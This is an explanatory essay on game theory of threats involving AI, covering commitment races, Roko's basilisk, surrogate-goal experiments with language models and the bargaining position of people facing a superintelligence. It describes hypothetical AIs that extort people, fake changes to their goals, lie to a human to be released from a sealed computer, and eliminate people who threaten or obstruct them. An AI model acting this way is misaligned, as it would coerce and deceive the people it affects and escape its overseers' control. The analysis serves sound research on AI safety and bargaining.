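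*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later the AIs meet and end up in all-out war.

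These two standards can give quite different results. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, and Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice about $67 and Bob about $33, because the most she could gain is twice the most he could. If each has promised to punish the other for demanding more than their own preferred standard allows, no division will satisfy them both, and each will see the other as the aggressor.

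One objection is that people seldom fight such ruinous battles. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, which would make devastating commitments easier to make and more credible. The AI might also be harder to retaliate against. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which he suggests could have gone very badly if she had been able to make binding commitments. He says he isn't certain commitment races are a big problem.

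One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect, so that each party can withdraw after seeing what the others have done. This might keep parties who accept the delay from accidentally binding themselves to incompatible commitments, but humans couldn't easily impose it on a superintelligence.

In a race to commit first, a superintelligence could bind itself far more firmly than most people can. But an AI that learns from human writing will know a good deal about how people respond to threats before it can rewrite itself, so humans may have moved first in Kokotajlo's sense. This would help only people who really would refuse to give in, and only if the AI used what it knew.

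### Opponents that never adapt

A threatener that will never adapt is like a stone with "threat" written on it. Yudkowsky has applied the same comparison to targets, arguing that they should behave like stones. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a forum question from May 2025, quotes his argument and challenges it.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The nuclear version adds a third option, Nuke, which makes both players lose 100 if either chooses it. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. You could program yourself to choose Nuke unless your opponent cooperates while you defect. A naive opponent would give in. But you would have no reason to write such a program against a rock that always defects, because a rock can't respond to it.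 Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should be able to respond to offers of trade, which can move both players from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but should be as unresponsive to threats as a rock.

The person asking the question says the threatener has a good reason to nuke the rock. If turning yourself into a rock made you safe, every victim would do it. Nuking the occasional rock keeps the other victims convinced that they should surrender.

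Nuking a rock, meaning a target that refuses whatever the threat, makes sense only if enough other victims are watching. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator is worth 3, mutual defection is worth 1, and nuking a rock leaves the threatener 101 worse off than defecting against it. Each victim who surrenders is then worth an extra 2, so the threatener has to keep at least 51 victims surrendering for every rock it nukes. Those victims must also learn about the nuking and not have become rocks themselves. With a large enough audience, a superintelligence would have a reason to threaten someone it knew would refuse, because punishing her would affect what other people do.

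The questioner adds that a threatener of this kind has become a rock that always attacks, and asks whether a follower of FDT would really choose to be nuked by it. Defenders of the theory usually answer that it depends on why the rock is there. If a boulder rolls down a hill towards your car, you swerve, because your policy doesn't affect how many boulders come loose. If somebody pushed the boulder because drivers swerve, you should keep going, since people would push fewer boulders at drivers known not to swerve. By this standard, the target should not give way to an agent that turned itself into a rock because it expected others to give way.

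This is a sensible distinction, but it requires you to know the boulder's history, and a driver who wrongly decides that somebody pushed it will die. A threatener therefore has reason to make its commitment look like an accident of nature, or to send a messenger who has no authority to change the terms. It isn't clear how the distinction applies to an AI that learned to punish refusals in training, without anyone intending it to. Deriving any of these verdicts from a formal version of the theory also seems to be an open problem.

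### Giving in at random

Mikhail Samin has proposed a rule for targets that lies between always giving in and always refusing. It comes from Yudkowsky's fiction, where children learn it by playing the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Suppose that an even split is fair and that the proposer offers her $4. She accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if she accepts, so he expects slightly less than the $5 he would have had from a fair offer. If he offers her $1, she accepts with a probability just below 5/9. She still gets something from most bad offers, but he can't expect to gain by making them.

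The rule works in the same way against threats. Let G be what the threatener gets if the target yields, D what it loses if she doesn't, and F its fair share. If she yields with probability q, threatening leaves the threatener with qG − (1 − q)D on average. This is less than its fair share as long as

q < (F + D) / (G + D)

In the game of chicken above, G is 5 and D is 100. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each of them on average, so Samin takes 2 as the fair share. The limit on q is then 102/105, or about 97.1%. If the target yields 97% of the time, a driver who commits to going straight expects to gain 4.85 from her yielding and lose 3 from crashes. His net gain of 1.85 is less than the 2 he would expect from the coin toss.

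Samin's target sets her probability of complying just below the break-even rate at which threatening her would pay. If the other driver in a game of chicken commits to going straight anyway, she loses 3.97 on average, compared with 1 if she always swerved and 100 if she never did. The rule therefore gives threateners the same reason to stay away as outright refusal does, but the target loses far less if one of them commits anyway.

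But the target has to know the threatener's payoffs to choose how often to yield. If winning is worth 6 to the threatener instead of 5, and she yields 97% of the time, its expected payoff is 2.82, which makes threatening worthwhile. How often she can yield without making threats worthwhile depends most on how much the threatener loses when she refuses.

| Threatener's gain if the target yields | Its loss if she refuses | Its fair share | Target must yield less often than |
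|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2 | 97.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 1% |

The fair share is zero in the bottom two rows because an ordinary blackmailer is entitled to nothing. A superintelligence that would lose almost nothing by doing harm would be in the last row, and a target following the rule would have to refuse it 99% of the time. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in at all. Most people threatened by a superintelligence would know very little about its payoffs, so for them the rule would be nearly the same as always refusing, with all the risks of that policy.

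The rule doesn't strictly require a shared view of fairness. If Alice thinks she deserves $6 of the $10 and Bob thinks they should split it evenly, he still accepts her offer of $4 about five times in six. Otherwise they both get nothing. In a complicated negotiation with many such disagreements, they could lose almost as much as if Bob refused outright. Bob could reduce the loss by revising his idea of fairness whenever they fail to agree, but then Alice could win concessions by being stubborn.

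A refusal also has to be final. Otherwise the proposer can demand $9, which succeeds 5/9 of the time, and offer an even split if it fails. He then makes about $7.20 on average.

A superintelligence might predict the result of the target's random draw. The victim of mechanical blackmail could pay 99.9% of the time and still leave the blackmailer a dollar worse off on average, but only if the blackmailer couldn't foresee which victims would refuse. A blackmailer that could foresee the draw would threaten only those who would yield. The target therefore needs a source of randomness that the superintelligence can neither predict nor tamper with.

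Finally, she has to obey the draw. Three times in a hundred, she must choose a crash that she could still avoid and that does her no good at that point. Anyone who thinks it insane to refuse a blackmailer's demand for one dollar will think this insane too. A person who met stones regularly and always followed the rule would more likely than not crash by the 23rd stone.

### An AI that changes its own goals

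A threatener can ensure that it will carry out its threats by changing what it wants. An agent normally has good reason to keep its goals as they are. A machine that wants paperclips, for example, would expect fewer paperclips to result if it came to want thumbtacks instead, so it would avoid the change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss an exception noticed by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An agent might give itself a desire for costly revenge and reveal this to an opponent to deter an attack.

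Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would usually have to hold before an AI changed its goals: it must expect the change to serve its old goals better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals, at least in part. If the AI visibly changes its goals so that it would hate to break its word, its targets have a reason to believe it will punish them for refusing. By its original goals, it still loses C every time it punishes someone, so it needs the higher compliance rate that comes from never bluffing.

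The AI's choice of new goal also matters. If it hates breaking its word, it still gains nothing from threatening someone who is certain to refuse, and it has more reason than before to avoid her. If it enjoys punishing refusers, it has a reason to seek them out. The desire for revenge that Omohundro describes could have either effect, depending on whether the AI wants revenge on people who have wronged it or wants there to be more people to take revenge on.

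A target could use the same method to make itself hate giving in, but it would need a definition of blackmail. Miller and colleagues point out that this is hard to write, because it has to cover an opponent who won't settle for less than $80 out of $100 but not a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95. The $80 opponent is their example of how an AI could gain in a negotiation by changing its goals. If the AI would find anything less than $80 intolerable, the other side will probably accept $20. If both sides have made the same change, neither gets anything, which is the same problem as in the steering-wheel example.

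The three conditions fit a superintelligence dealing with humans rather badly. An AI that is by far the most powerful agent doesn't need to worry about how others treat it, and Miller and colleagues expect such an AI to keep its original goals. Humans would also struggle to tell whether its goals had really changed. The AI would prefer to fake the change if it could, since it would then get the benefit without acting on the new goal. It might also arrange for its old goals to return later, for instance by hiding a virus near its own code. So people would have good reason to doubt its claims about its goals, although they might be convinced once it had punished somebody.

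Miller and colleagues also describe an AI that changes its goals to make its enemies useful. A machine that wants paperclips of any colour expects to meet hostile agents. It changes itself so that it would suffer greatly if anyone made green paperclips, and makes this known. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and the universe ends up with more paperclips, as the machine originally wanted.

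### Redirecting threats to something harmless

Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, apply a similar trick to threats. Suppose an AI agent handles Bob's business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal by making it care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work on the agent. Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses and she burns the money.

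Giving Bob's agent a surrogate goal of avoiding burned money doesn't make Alice worse off, unlike a commitment to refuse all threats, so she has no reason to resist it or to race Bob to commit first. Bob also doesn't need to work out what a fair deal would be. But Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about burned money. If it cares equally about burned money and harm to Bob, she also has no particular reason to choose the harmless threat. To give her one, Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against him personally, but the agent would then risk refusing more threats if Alice doesn't notice or understand the surrogate goal.

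In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can behave in this way. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive entry in its online directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

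The researchers wanted each model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They estimated these rates by sampling 20 answers per scenario. They first had to adjust the models' instructions, because some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

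The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which means training the model further, in this case on examples of the desired responses. The third split the work into three steps: the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated any such threat into the ordinary threat it stood for, and responded to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't see that the original threat was harmless when it chose its response. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the translating.

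Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best. The three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers could fine-tune only GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when they did so in April 2024. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal shouldn't affect what an agent does when nobody is threatening it. For example, Bob wouldn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. To test this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% when the models could reason before answering, and by more than 10% when they couldn't.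 Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions, but didn't affect GPT-4's results. Overall, the three-step method performed best.

The experiments tested how targets respond, but not whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. The models could only give in or refuse. A real target might answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that paid for part of this work, is planning further tests of how AIs handle such arrangements. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) says it is unclear how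 well evidence from current AIs will apply to future ones.

Surrogate goals reduce the harm to people when a threat fails, but they don't reduce a superintelligence's reason to make threats, because the payment, the resources needed to punish and the chance of compliance all stay the same. To benefit, a person would need an AI agent to respond to threats for her, since she can't just decide to care whether a stranger burns money. Even then, a superintelligence that wanted to make an example of her would have little use for threatening to burn its own money, because doing so wouldn't frighten anyone else.

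## Roko's basilisk, a threat from an AI that does not yet exist

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to bring it about. Unlike the threateners in the cases so far, this AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't send a letter, run a program or throw a steering wheel out of the window. Punishing people wouldn't change what they had done, but if they had expected the punishment, they might have helped, and the AI would have existed sooner. People came to call the idea Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument would supposedly put you in danger.

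In Roko's post, as quoted on LessWrong's page about the basilisk, a benevolent superintelligence has committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to human survival but did not give all their disposable income to averting them. Fear of this punishment would increase donations and make a good future more likely. Roko thought the punishment would be unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian". He was criticising coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would pursue human goals in a way that allowed for moral progress.

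Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI, as Rob Bensinger points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). Many later accounts instead treat the argument as a reason to donate. When another user objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute where Yudkowsky worked, rather than more money, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

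Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which made it much better known. He later said that he had never thought Roko's version could work, but that he feared some unknown variant might, and was furious with Roko for publishing something Roko himself believed could harm readers.

Yudkowsky also denies that a benevolent AI would behave like this. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as putting the probability at about zero and saying that he would have built a different AI if he had expected otherwise. If he is right, Roko's criticism of coherent extrapolated volition fails. But the threat doesn't depend on the AI being benevolent. In later versions, the AI has some quite different goal and would achieve more of it by existing sooner.

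### A threat that the target works out for herself

LessWrong's page reconstructs the argument with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, a program that will do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she didn't. She knows this from reading his source code, and she is certain that somebody will run him one day. She therefore leaves him the money, even though he has never sent her a threat and does not yet exist.

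For this to work, Alice must be able to model Bob well enough to tell whether he would really punish her. Bob's choice must depend on her modelling, so that he punishes because a Bob who wouldn't punish would have got no money, and Alice must yield to the threat. A real AI would also have to find out what she did and be able to reach her. If she had died, it would have to simulate her and hurt the simulation, and this would have to be something she cared about while she was alive.

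Bob can't do this if he follows CDT. He would see that Alice has already made her decision, and he wouldn't spend anything on punishing her for it. Alice would find this in his code and keep her money.

In Roko's argument, Bob follows timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, a CDT agent defects, but an agent following timeless decision theory cooperates because the two will choose alike. Alice runs a sort of copy of Bob's decision when she models him, so he can treat her expectation as varying with his choice, and Roko argues that he chooses to punish.

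In the gain formula, c is zero, because Alice does the work of making the threat. If Bob always punishes a refusal, his gain is

(q1 − q0)B − (1 − q1)C

Here q1 is the chance that Alice helps if Bob will punish her for not helping, and q0 is the chance that she helps if he won't. If she helps because she wrongly fears punishment, that counts towards q0. So Bob gains from punishing only if Alice's behaviour depends on what he will actually do, and not just on her fear of him.

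### Punishing people for what they have already done

LessWrong users objected straight away that an AI which already existed would see punishment as a waste of resources. This is an objection to the premise that Bob's choice depends on Alice's modelling. In a 2014 Reddit comment, Yudkowsky called it the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. But he added that the standard way to make the objection precise uses causal decision theory (CDT), under which punishing can't be worthwhile because the future can't cause the past. Anyone who thinks that two copies of an agent should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma has already rejected that reasoning.

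Punishing people might take few resources. A superintelligence might be able to simulate and hurt one person using almost none, and it could punish only a few people, chosen at random. The objection therefore depends on Bob gaining nothing at all from punishing, which is true if he follows CDT.

If Bob began with CDT, he would leave Alice alone even after improving himself. One argument that a superintelligence wouldn't follow CDT is that an AI that began with it would rewrite itself, because FDT agents do better when others can predict them. But, as in retro blackmail, the AI would do so only for the sake of predictions that the rewriting could still influence, and Alice modelled Bob before he had any code.

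People who still worry about the basilisk reply that an AI might adopt FDT before it was superintelligent, or might care about how many possible worlds contain it. Either could happen, but an AI can learn about a decision theory without adopting it, so somebody would have to build or train Bob to reason like this, perhaps by accident.

Such a Bob would have to ask which policy makes it more likely that he exists, even though he knows he does. The victim of mechanical blackmail does much the same when she thinks about a world with no letter while holding the letter. Someone who admires her for refusing can't dismiss Bob's reasoning just because it is strange.

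### How much Alice would have to know

Yudkowsky also doubts that Alice can model Bob. In 2010 he wrote angrily, in capitals, that people should not think about superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. He added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail. In 2014 he wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to make themselves a target even if they tried.

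A real Alice has no source code to read, only an argument from a forum that is the same whether or not the AI would punish her. Her behaviour can't depend on the AI's choice, so q1 equals q0 and the AI loses by punishing. If the argument frightens her into giving away her savings, the AI gets that help whether or not it later punishes her.

One reply is that the threatened person needs to understand only the small part of a superintelligent mind that decides whether to punish her, and that this part might follow reasoning simple enough for her to follow too. Similarly, a weak chess player can be confident that a strong program will usually sacrifice a pawn before a queen, even though she can't foresee its moves.

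The comparison fails because the chess player relies on the rules of chess, which make a queen more useful than a pawn whatever the player believes about the program. Punishing Alice, however, is useful only if she can tell a Bob who would punish her from one who wouldn't, so she can't assume that it is useful in order to conclude that she can tell them apart. She may well know that a superintelligence would think of Roko's argument, but she can't infer from this that it would act on it.

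A better reply is that if Bob loses little by punishing Alice, even a very weak connection between his choice and hers would give him reason to do it. Suppose that he values her help a million times as much as he would lose by punishing her, and that she has about a 10% chance of helping. Punishing her is then worthwhile if it raises that chance by a little under one in a million. Critics of the basilisk say that the actual increase is far smaller, because a superintelligence would know that she could not tell what it would do. They may be right, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure the increase.

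The connection could also work against Bob. A Bob who really would punish people might be slightly more likely to have frightened Alice into helping him, or to have driven her to oppose him. Because the connection is so faint, Bob would have to work out its direction as well as its size before he had any reason to punish.

According to LessWrong's page, nobody has formally shown that any decision theory of this family gives in to blackmail, or in what circumstances one would. One way to make progress would be to write a program whose reasoning leads it to give in to such a threat, and then check every step of that reasoning.

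### Getting the help without paying to punish

Even if Alice understood Bob fairly well, he would prefer that she believe in the punishment without his having to carry it out. Yudkowsky compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where you do best by defecting while the other player cooperates because he expects you to cooperate. Bob defects by punishing no one, whether or not Alice helped him. This is also an objection to the premise that Bob's choice depends on Alice's modelling, and it gets stronger as her model of him gets worse.

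One commenter under Bensinger's post replied that a Bob who behaved like this would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although Roko's argument assumes that he would take only one. But an agent like Bob takes one box because the predictor is too good to fool. If he could get the predictor to expect one box and then take both, he would prefer that. To predict Bob as reliably, Alice would have to recognise that a superintelligence intended to break its word, years before it existed.

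Another commenter objected that the AI would have to fool people who lived before it did, which it can't do. That is true, but the AI doesn't have to do anything. If Alice has frightened herself into helping, Bob has already benefited by the time he exists. If she has kept her money because she decided he wouldn't bother to punish her, she would have decided the same even if Bob had meant to punish her, so punishing her would gain him nothing.

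Yudkowsky allows that two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other, both keen to cooperate, might overcome this difficulty. But Alice has no reason to try, because learning to tell whether Bob was bluffing would take enormous effort and, if she succeeded, would give him a reason not to bluff.

### Ignoring the threat

In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky also said that Alice should take part in any trade with distant agents that benefits both sides, and ignore every attempt at blackmail. If she ignores blackmail, the premise that she yields is false, and Bob has no more reason to punish her than the mechanical blackmailer has to write to someone who won't pay. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't yet prove this formally.

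A commenter under Bensinger's post pointed out that humans can't reliably commit themselves to anything, and that Bob might have committed first to ignoring their commitments. The reply was that people sometimes give in to blackmail and sometimes resist it. Roko showed neither that rationality requires us to give in nor that some human weakness makes it inevitable, and he needed to show one of these to establish that we are all in danger.

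This is a fair answer to Roko, but a policy of refusing protects only the people who would keep to it, and Bob doesn't need everybody to give in. In the earlier example, where a threatener lost 50 by punishing a refuser, the threatener still came out ahead if about six people in a hundred gave in.

There is little sign that six people in a hundred would help. Roko reported that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had terrible nightmares about the idea. A commenter in the discussion *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thinks that nobody has changed how much they invest in creating AI because of it, although he had met two people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for their work. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that hope of a reward may motivate people at least as well as fear. Fear might also work against the AI, because people who seriously expected it to torture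 them would have a strong reason to stop anyone from building it, as Roko wanted.

Some people worry that they have understood the argument too well and that it is now too late for them to commit to refusing. This worry combines a rule about timing from CDT with a threat from FDT. On CDT, a commitment can influence only what comes after it, but a Bob who follows CDT won't punish anyone for the past. On FDT, Bob might have a reason to punish, but Alice's refusal counts whenever she makes it, just as the victim of mechanical blackmail can still refuse after receiving the letter.

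That won't help someone who is sure that he would give in. Someone argued to one such person that hardly anybody makes himself a target, so threats of this kind don't work and no AI has a reason to make them, but conceded that this argument fails for a man determined to be the exception. Such a man has to rely instead on the objections that Bob can't get anything more out of him by punishing him, and that Bob doesn't have to do anything to get a frightened man's help.

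### AIs that want opposite things

People might build many different AIs. Suppose that one of them would punish Alice for failing to help it, and that another, which hates the first, would punish her for helping. She can't satisfy both, and she has no good way to tell which of them will exist. This is an objection to the premise that she can model Bob, because she doesn't even know which Bob to model. Critics make the same complaint about Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God in case there is a hell, since a different god might punish you for believing. The resemblance is close enough for the anthropologist Beth Singler to have called an article *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*

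The usual reply is that the possibilities don't cancel out. An AI is more likely to want to exist than not to, and all these AIs would come from this planet, perhaps quite soon. We can't say the same of most of the gods in Pascal's problem. This reply seems right. If there is a 1% chance of an AI that punishes people for not helping and a 0.9% chance of one that punishes them just as badly for helping, then helping lowers Alice's risk by a tenth of a percentage point. With a bad enough punishment, that could justify almost any sacrifice, but only if she is willing to multiply very large harms by probabilities she has more or less made up.

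But rivals also make Alice less useful to Bob. He has a reason to punish her only if her behaviour depends on what he would do, and the more AIs she has to consider, the less her behaviour depends on what any one of them would do.

The AIs might cooperate to threaten Alice together, since nearly all of them would rather exist than not. One objection is that AIs with different goals have no more reason to ally with each other than with an AI that cares about people, and making one of them more likely makes the others less likely. If they did form a coalition, it would get what it wanted whichever member people built, so Alice's help would matter to it only if it led people to build one sooner, or to build one when they otherwise wouldn't have.

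A different commenter under Bensinger's post imagined the rivals bidding for support. Roko's basilisk offers only to spare its helpers from punishment. Roko's Judge makes the same threat but adds a wonderful reward for helpers, so people prefer it. Roko's Discounter offers the Judge's terms for one cent. Roko's Benefactor drops the threat and keeps the reward, which wins over people who dislike suffering. Someone replied that the winner would be Roko's Deceiver, which promises everything and delivers nothing. The reply is more convincing, because a CDT agent gains nothing by rewarding someone who has already helped or punishing someone who hasn't. None of these AIs exists yet to announce its terms, so Alice has to imagine all the bids herself.

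### If you might already be in the simulation

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* opens with a version that is meant to get around the policy of ignoring blackmail. Suppose you ask yourself whether you should do all you can to create an observer who is asking this same question and who will suffer horribly if he answers no. If you answer no, you might turn out to be such an observer, created by somebody who answered yes. You haven't made a deal with anyone, and the danger, if there is one, is that you are already in your creator's power.

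The post then tries to show that this is likely. Perhaps one person in ten thousand thinks about the question in the world as it appears to be, but nearly everyone does in a world where people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations. The fact that you are thinking about it therefore favours the simulated world by a factor of 10,000.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the factor multiplies your starting probability. If you thought the simulated world had a one-in-a-million chance, you would now give it about 1%. The post's author also came to doubt the calculation. On another way of counting, each of the two worlds contains one observer who is you, so thinking about the question gives you no evidence about which world you are in.

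One answer in the discussion was that a rational agent would ask how much to take away from its other goals, not whether to do everything it can, and the answer could easily be nothing. Another was that the people most afraid of punishment by a simulator would be those who believe that such threats work. They would be too busy placating their own simulators to punish the dead, unless their simulators demanded it. Each simulator would then punish others only for fear of the one above. But someone at the top of the chain is not in a simulation, and would have to be so afraid of a nonexistent punisher that they spent a fortune on creating people to suffer.

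An AI can't be certain that it isn't in a simulation either. A commenter passed on Rolf Nelson's suggestion that people should commit to creating thousands of AIs that would simulate the whole situation and punish any simulated AI that tortured someone. A real AI, unsure whether it was simulated, might then behave well. The post's author thought this might work as a deterrent, but pointed out that anyone who carried it out would be creating minds to punish them for acting the wrong way, which is rather like what the basilisk does.

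## A superintelligence that needs something from many people

An AI that already exists, unlike Roko's basilisk, can make its own threats, and its targets can learn whether it will carry them out. Suppose it is far better than people at planning and prediction but still needs engineers to keep its power stations running, administrators to give it passwords, and officials not to switch it off.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains why an AI with almost any final goal would want such things. An AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi would have reason to acquire as many computers as it could and, if possible, to eliminate anything that threatened it. Bostrom notes that people might be threats and are certainly physical resources. But he says this reasoning lets us predict only what an AI will pursue, not how it will pursue it. An AI could therefore have reason to want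 a password without having reason to threaten the person who knows it.

The gain formula compares making a threat with doing nothing, so it can favour a threat even when the AI has a better option. Suppose a password is worth 1,000 to the AI, making a threat costs 10, and punishing a refusal costs 5,000. If an administrator is 90% likely to give in, the threat is worth 390 on average. But if she would sell the password for 400, buying it is worth 600. The AI should threaten her only if it is at least 93.5% sure that she will comply.

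### Taking and paying

A superintelligence couldn't take everything it wanted by force. Grace (2023) thinks ants have plenty to sell us, contrary to the common remark that advanced AI won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. By her rough estimate, people could support a colony of a million ants for about $5 a day, and the ants could do more than $5 worth of work, such as cleaning the floor of a small cafeteria. We can't get this work by force, since about all we can take from ants is their dirt and a few crumbs. We don't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want, but a superintelligence could tell us what it wants.

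It could therefore threaten us too. Grace thinks one useful message to send to ants would be "go over there and we won't kill you". A householder who would poison the ants anyway to clear her kitchen is only warning them. An AI that wanted the land under a town could give the residents the same warning. Refusing to move wouldn't protect them, because the AI would still want the land.

Grace also accepts that AI will probably someday do everything humans can. It would then not need to extort work from anyone, but it might still want people to keep out of its way.

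Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that wants to make paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare, and needs zinc that people own. The AI can take the zinc or pay for it, and does whichever leaves it better off. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson says the same reasoning applies if the AI could use force, fraud or blackmail.

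He then takes away people's protections one at a time. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes less zinc so they will stay. If they can't leave, it taxes them and lets them keep enough to make further production worthwhile. Suppose that taking everything would bring in 100 units of zinc this year and 10 in each later year, while a tax would bring in 40 every year. The AI prefers the tax if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

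In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves. Since the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, it pays for more in advance, if it is patient enough to wait for delivery.

But in this last case Thompson lets the AI choose only between stealing, trading and ignoring people. It can't threaten to hurt a miner who refuses to dig. People get paid because they would otherwise refuse to produce, and a threat is another way to overcome that refusal. Thompson discusses enslavement, and expects a patient AI to keep its slaves healthy enough to be productive. But he treats humanity as a single player. A million miners would respond to threats in different ways, and an AI that could tell which ones would resist might pay those and threaten the rest.

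Laws could make paying more attractive. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under today's laws, humans and AIs will probably be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property. Both sides could then make many small trades over a long period, which would benefit them far more than fighting. An AI with money and enforceable contracts would also have a better alternative to blackmail.

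Bargains could still fail. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that people would struggle to measure an AI's capabilities or understand how it works, and that neither side could easily make commitments the other would trust. The same problems would make the AI's threats harder to believe.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses deals in which people buy help from an AI, but some of the barriers also apply when an AI wants something from people. One barrier is that the people it deals with may have no authority to hand over what it wants. A technology company can't sell an AI a share of humanity's future or surrender one under threat. Another is that buyers can check some things only later. An AI can try a password at once, but an official who has agreed not to switch it off could later change her mind, so the AI might have to go on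 paying or threatening her for years.

### Why decision theory gives people no bargaining power

An AI following functional decision theory (FDT) cooperates only when that gets it more of what it wants. It would cooperate with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing either way. Some people have hoped that because such an AI would cooperate with its copy, it would also leave humanity a few stars. The theory's developers think this hope rests on a misunderstanding.

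A person can bargain with such an agent only if she controls something it wants and her decision to hand that over depends on what the agent will actually do in return. Suppose she can release an AI from a sealed computer, and it promises her half the universe if she does. She can't read its code well enough to tell whether it will keep its word. She guesses there is a 50% chance that it will, decides this is better than she can expect from the next AI, and releases it. But she would have made the same guess about an AI that was lying, so the AI loses nothing by lying and keeps the whole universe.

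People who could reliably tell an honest AI from a dishonest one would understand AI minds so well that they could probably build an AI that wanted to help them without getting anything in return. A superintelligence might also manipulate the person holding the key, which would make the bargain irrelevant.

Threatening the AI wouldn't help much either. People could vow that if the AI betrayed them, they would later create many copies of it and make the copies suffer. An FDT agent would probably ignore the threat, because an agent that gives in to such threats encourages others to make them.

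A refuser's bargaining power is limited in the same way. If the AI foresees that an engineer won't work under threat, it has no reason to threaten her, but it still wants the power station. It will turn to its next-best option, which might be paying her, lying to her or replacing her with a robot. It might also kill her if she stands in its way, and it would have no reason to announce this beforehand. Her refusal protects her from blackmail, but how the AI treats her otherwise depends on how useful she is and how easily it could get rid of her.

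### Persuading and deceiving

Persuasion is already a serious alternative to threats. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, comparing AI systems with laypeople, elite debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. The AIs changed people's attitudes more than any of these groups. They beat the debaters by 6 percentage points, even though the debaters had researched their issues in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses.

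In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI or a canvasser and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than people who had talked about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

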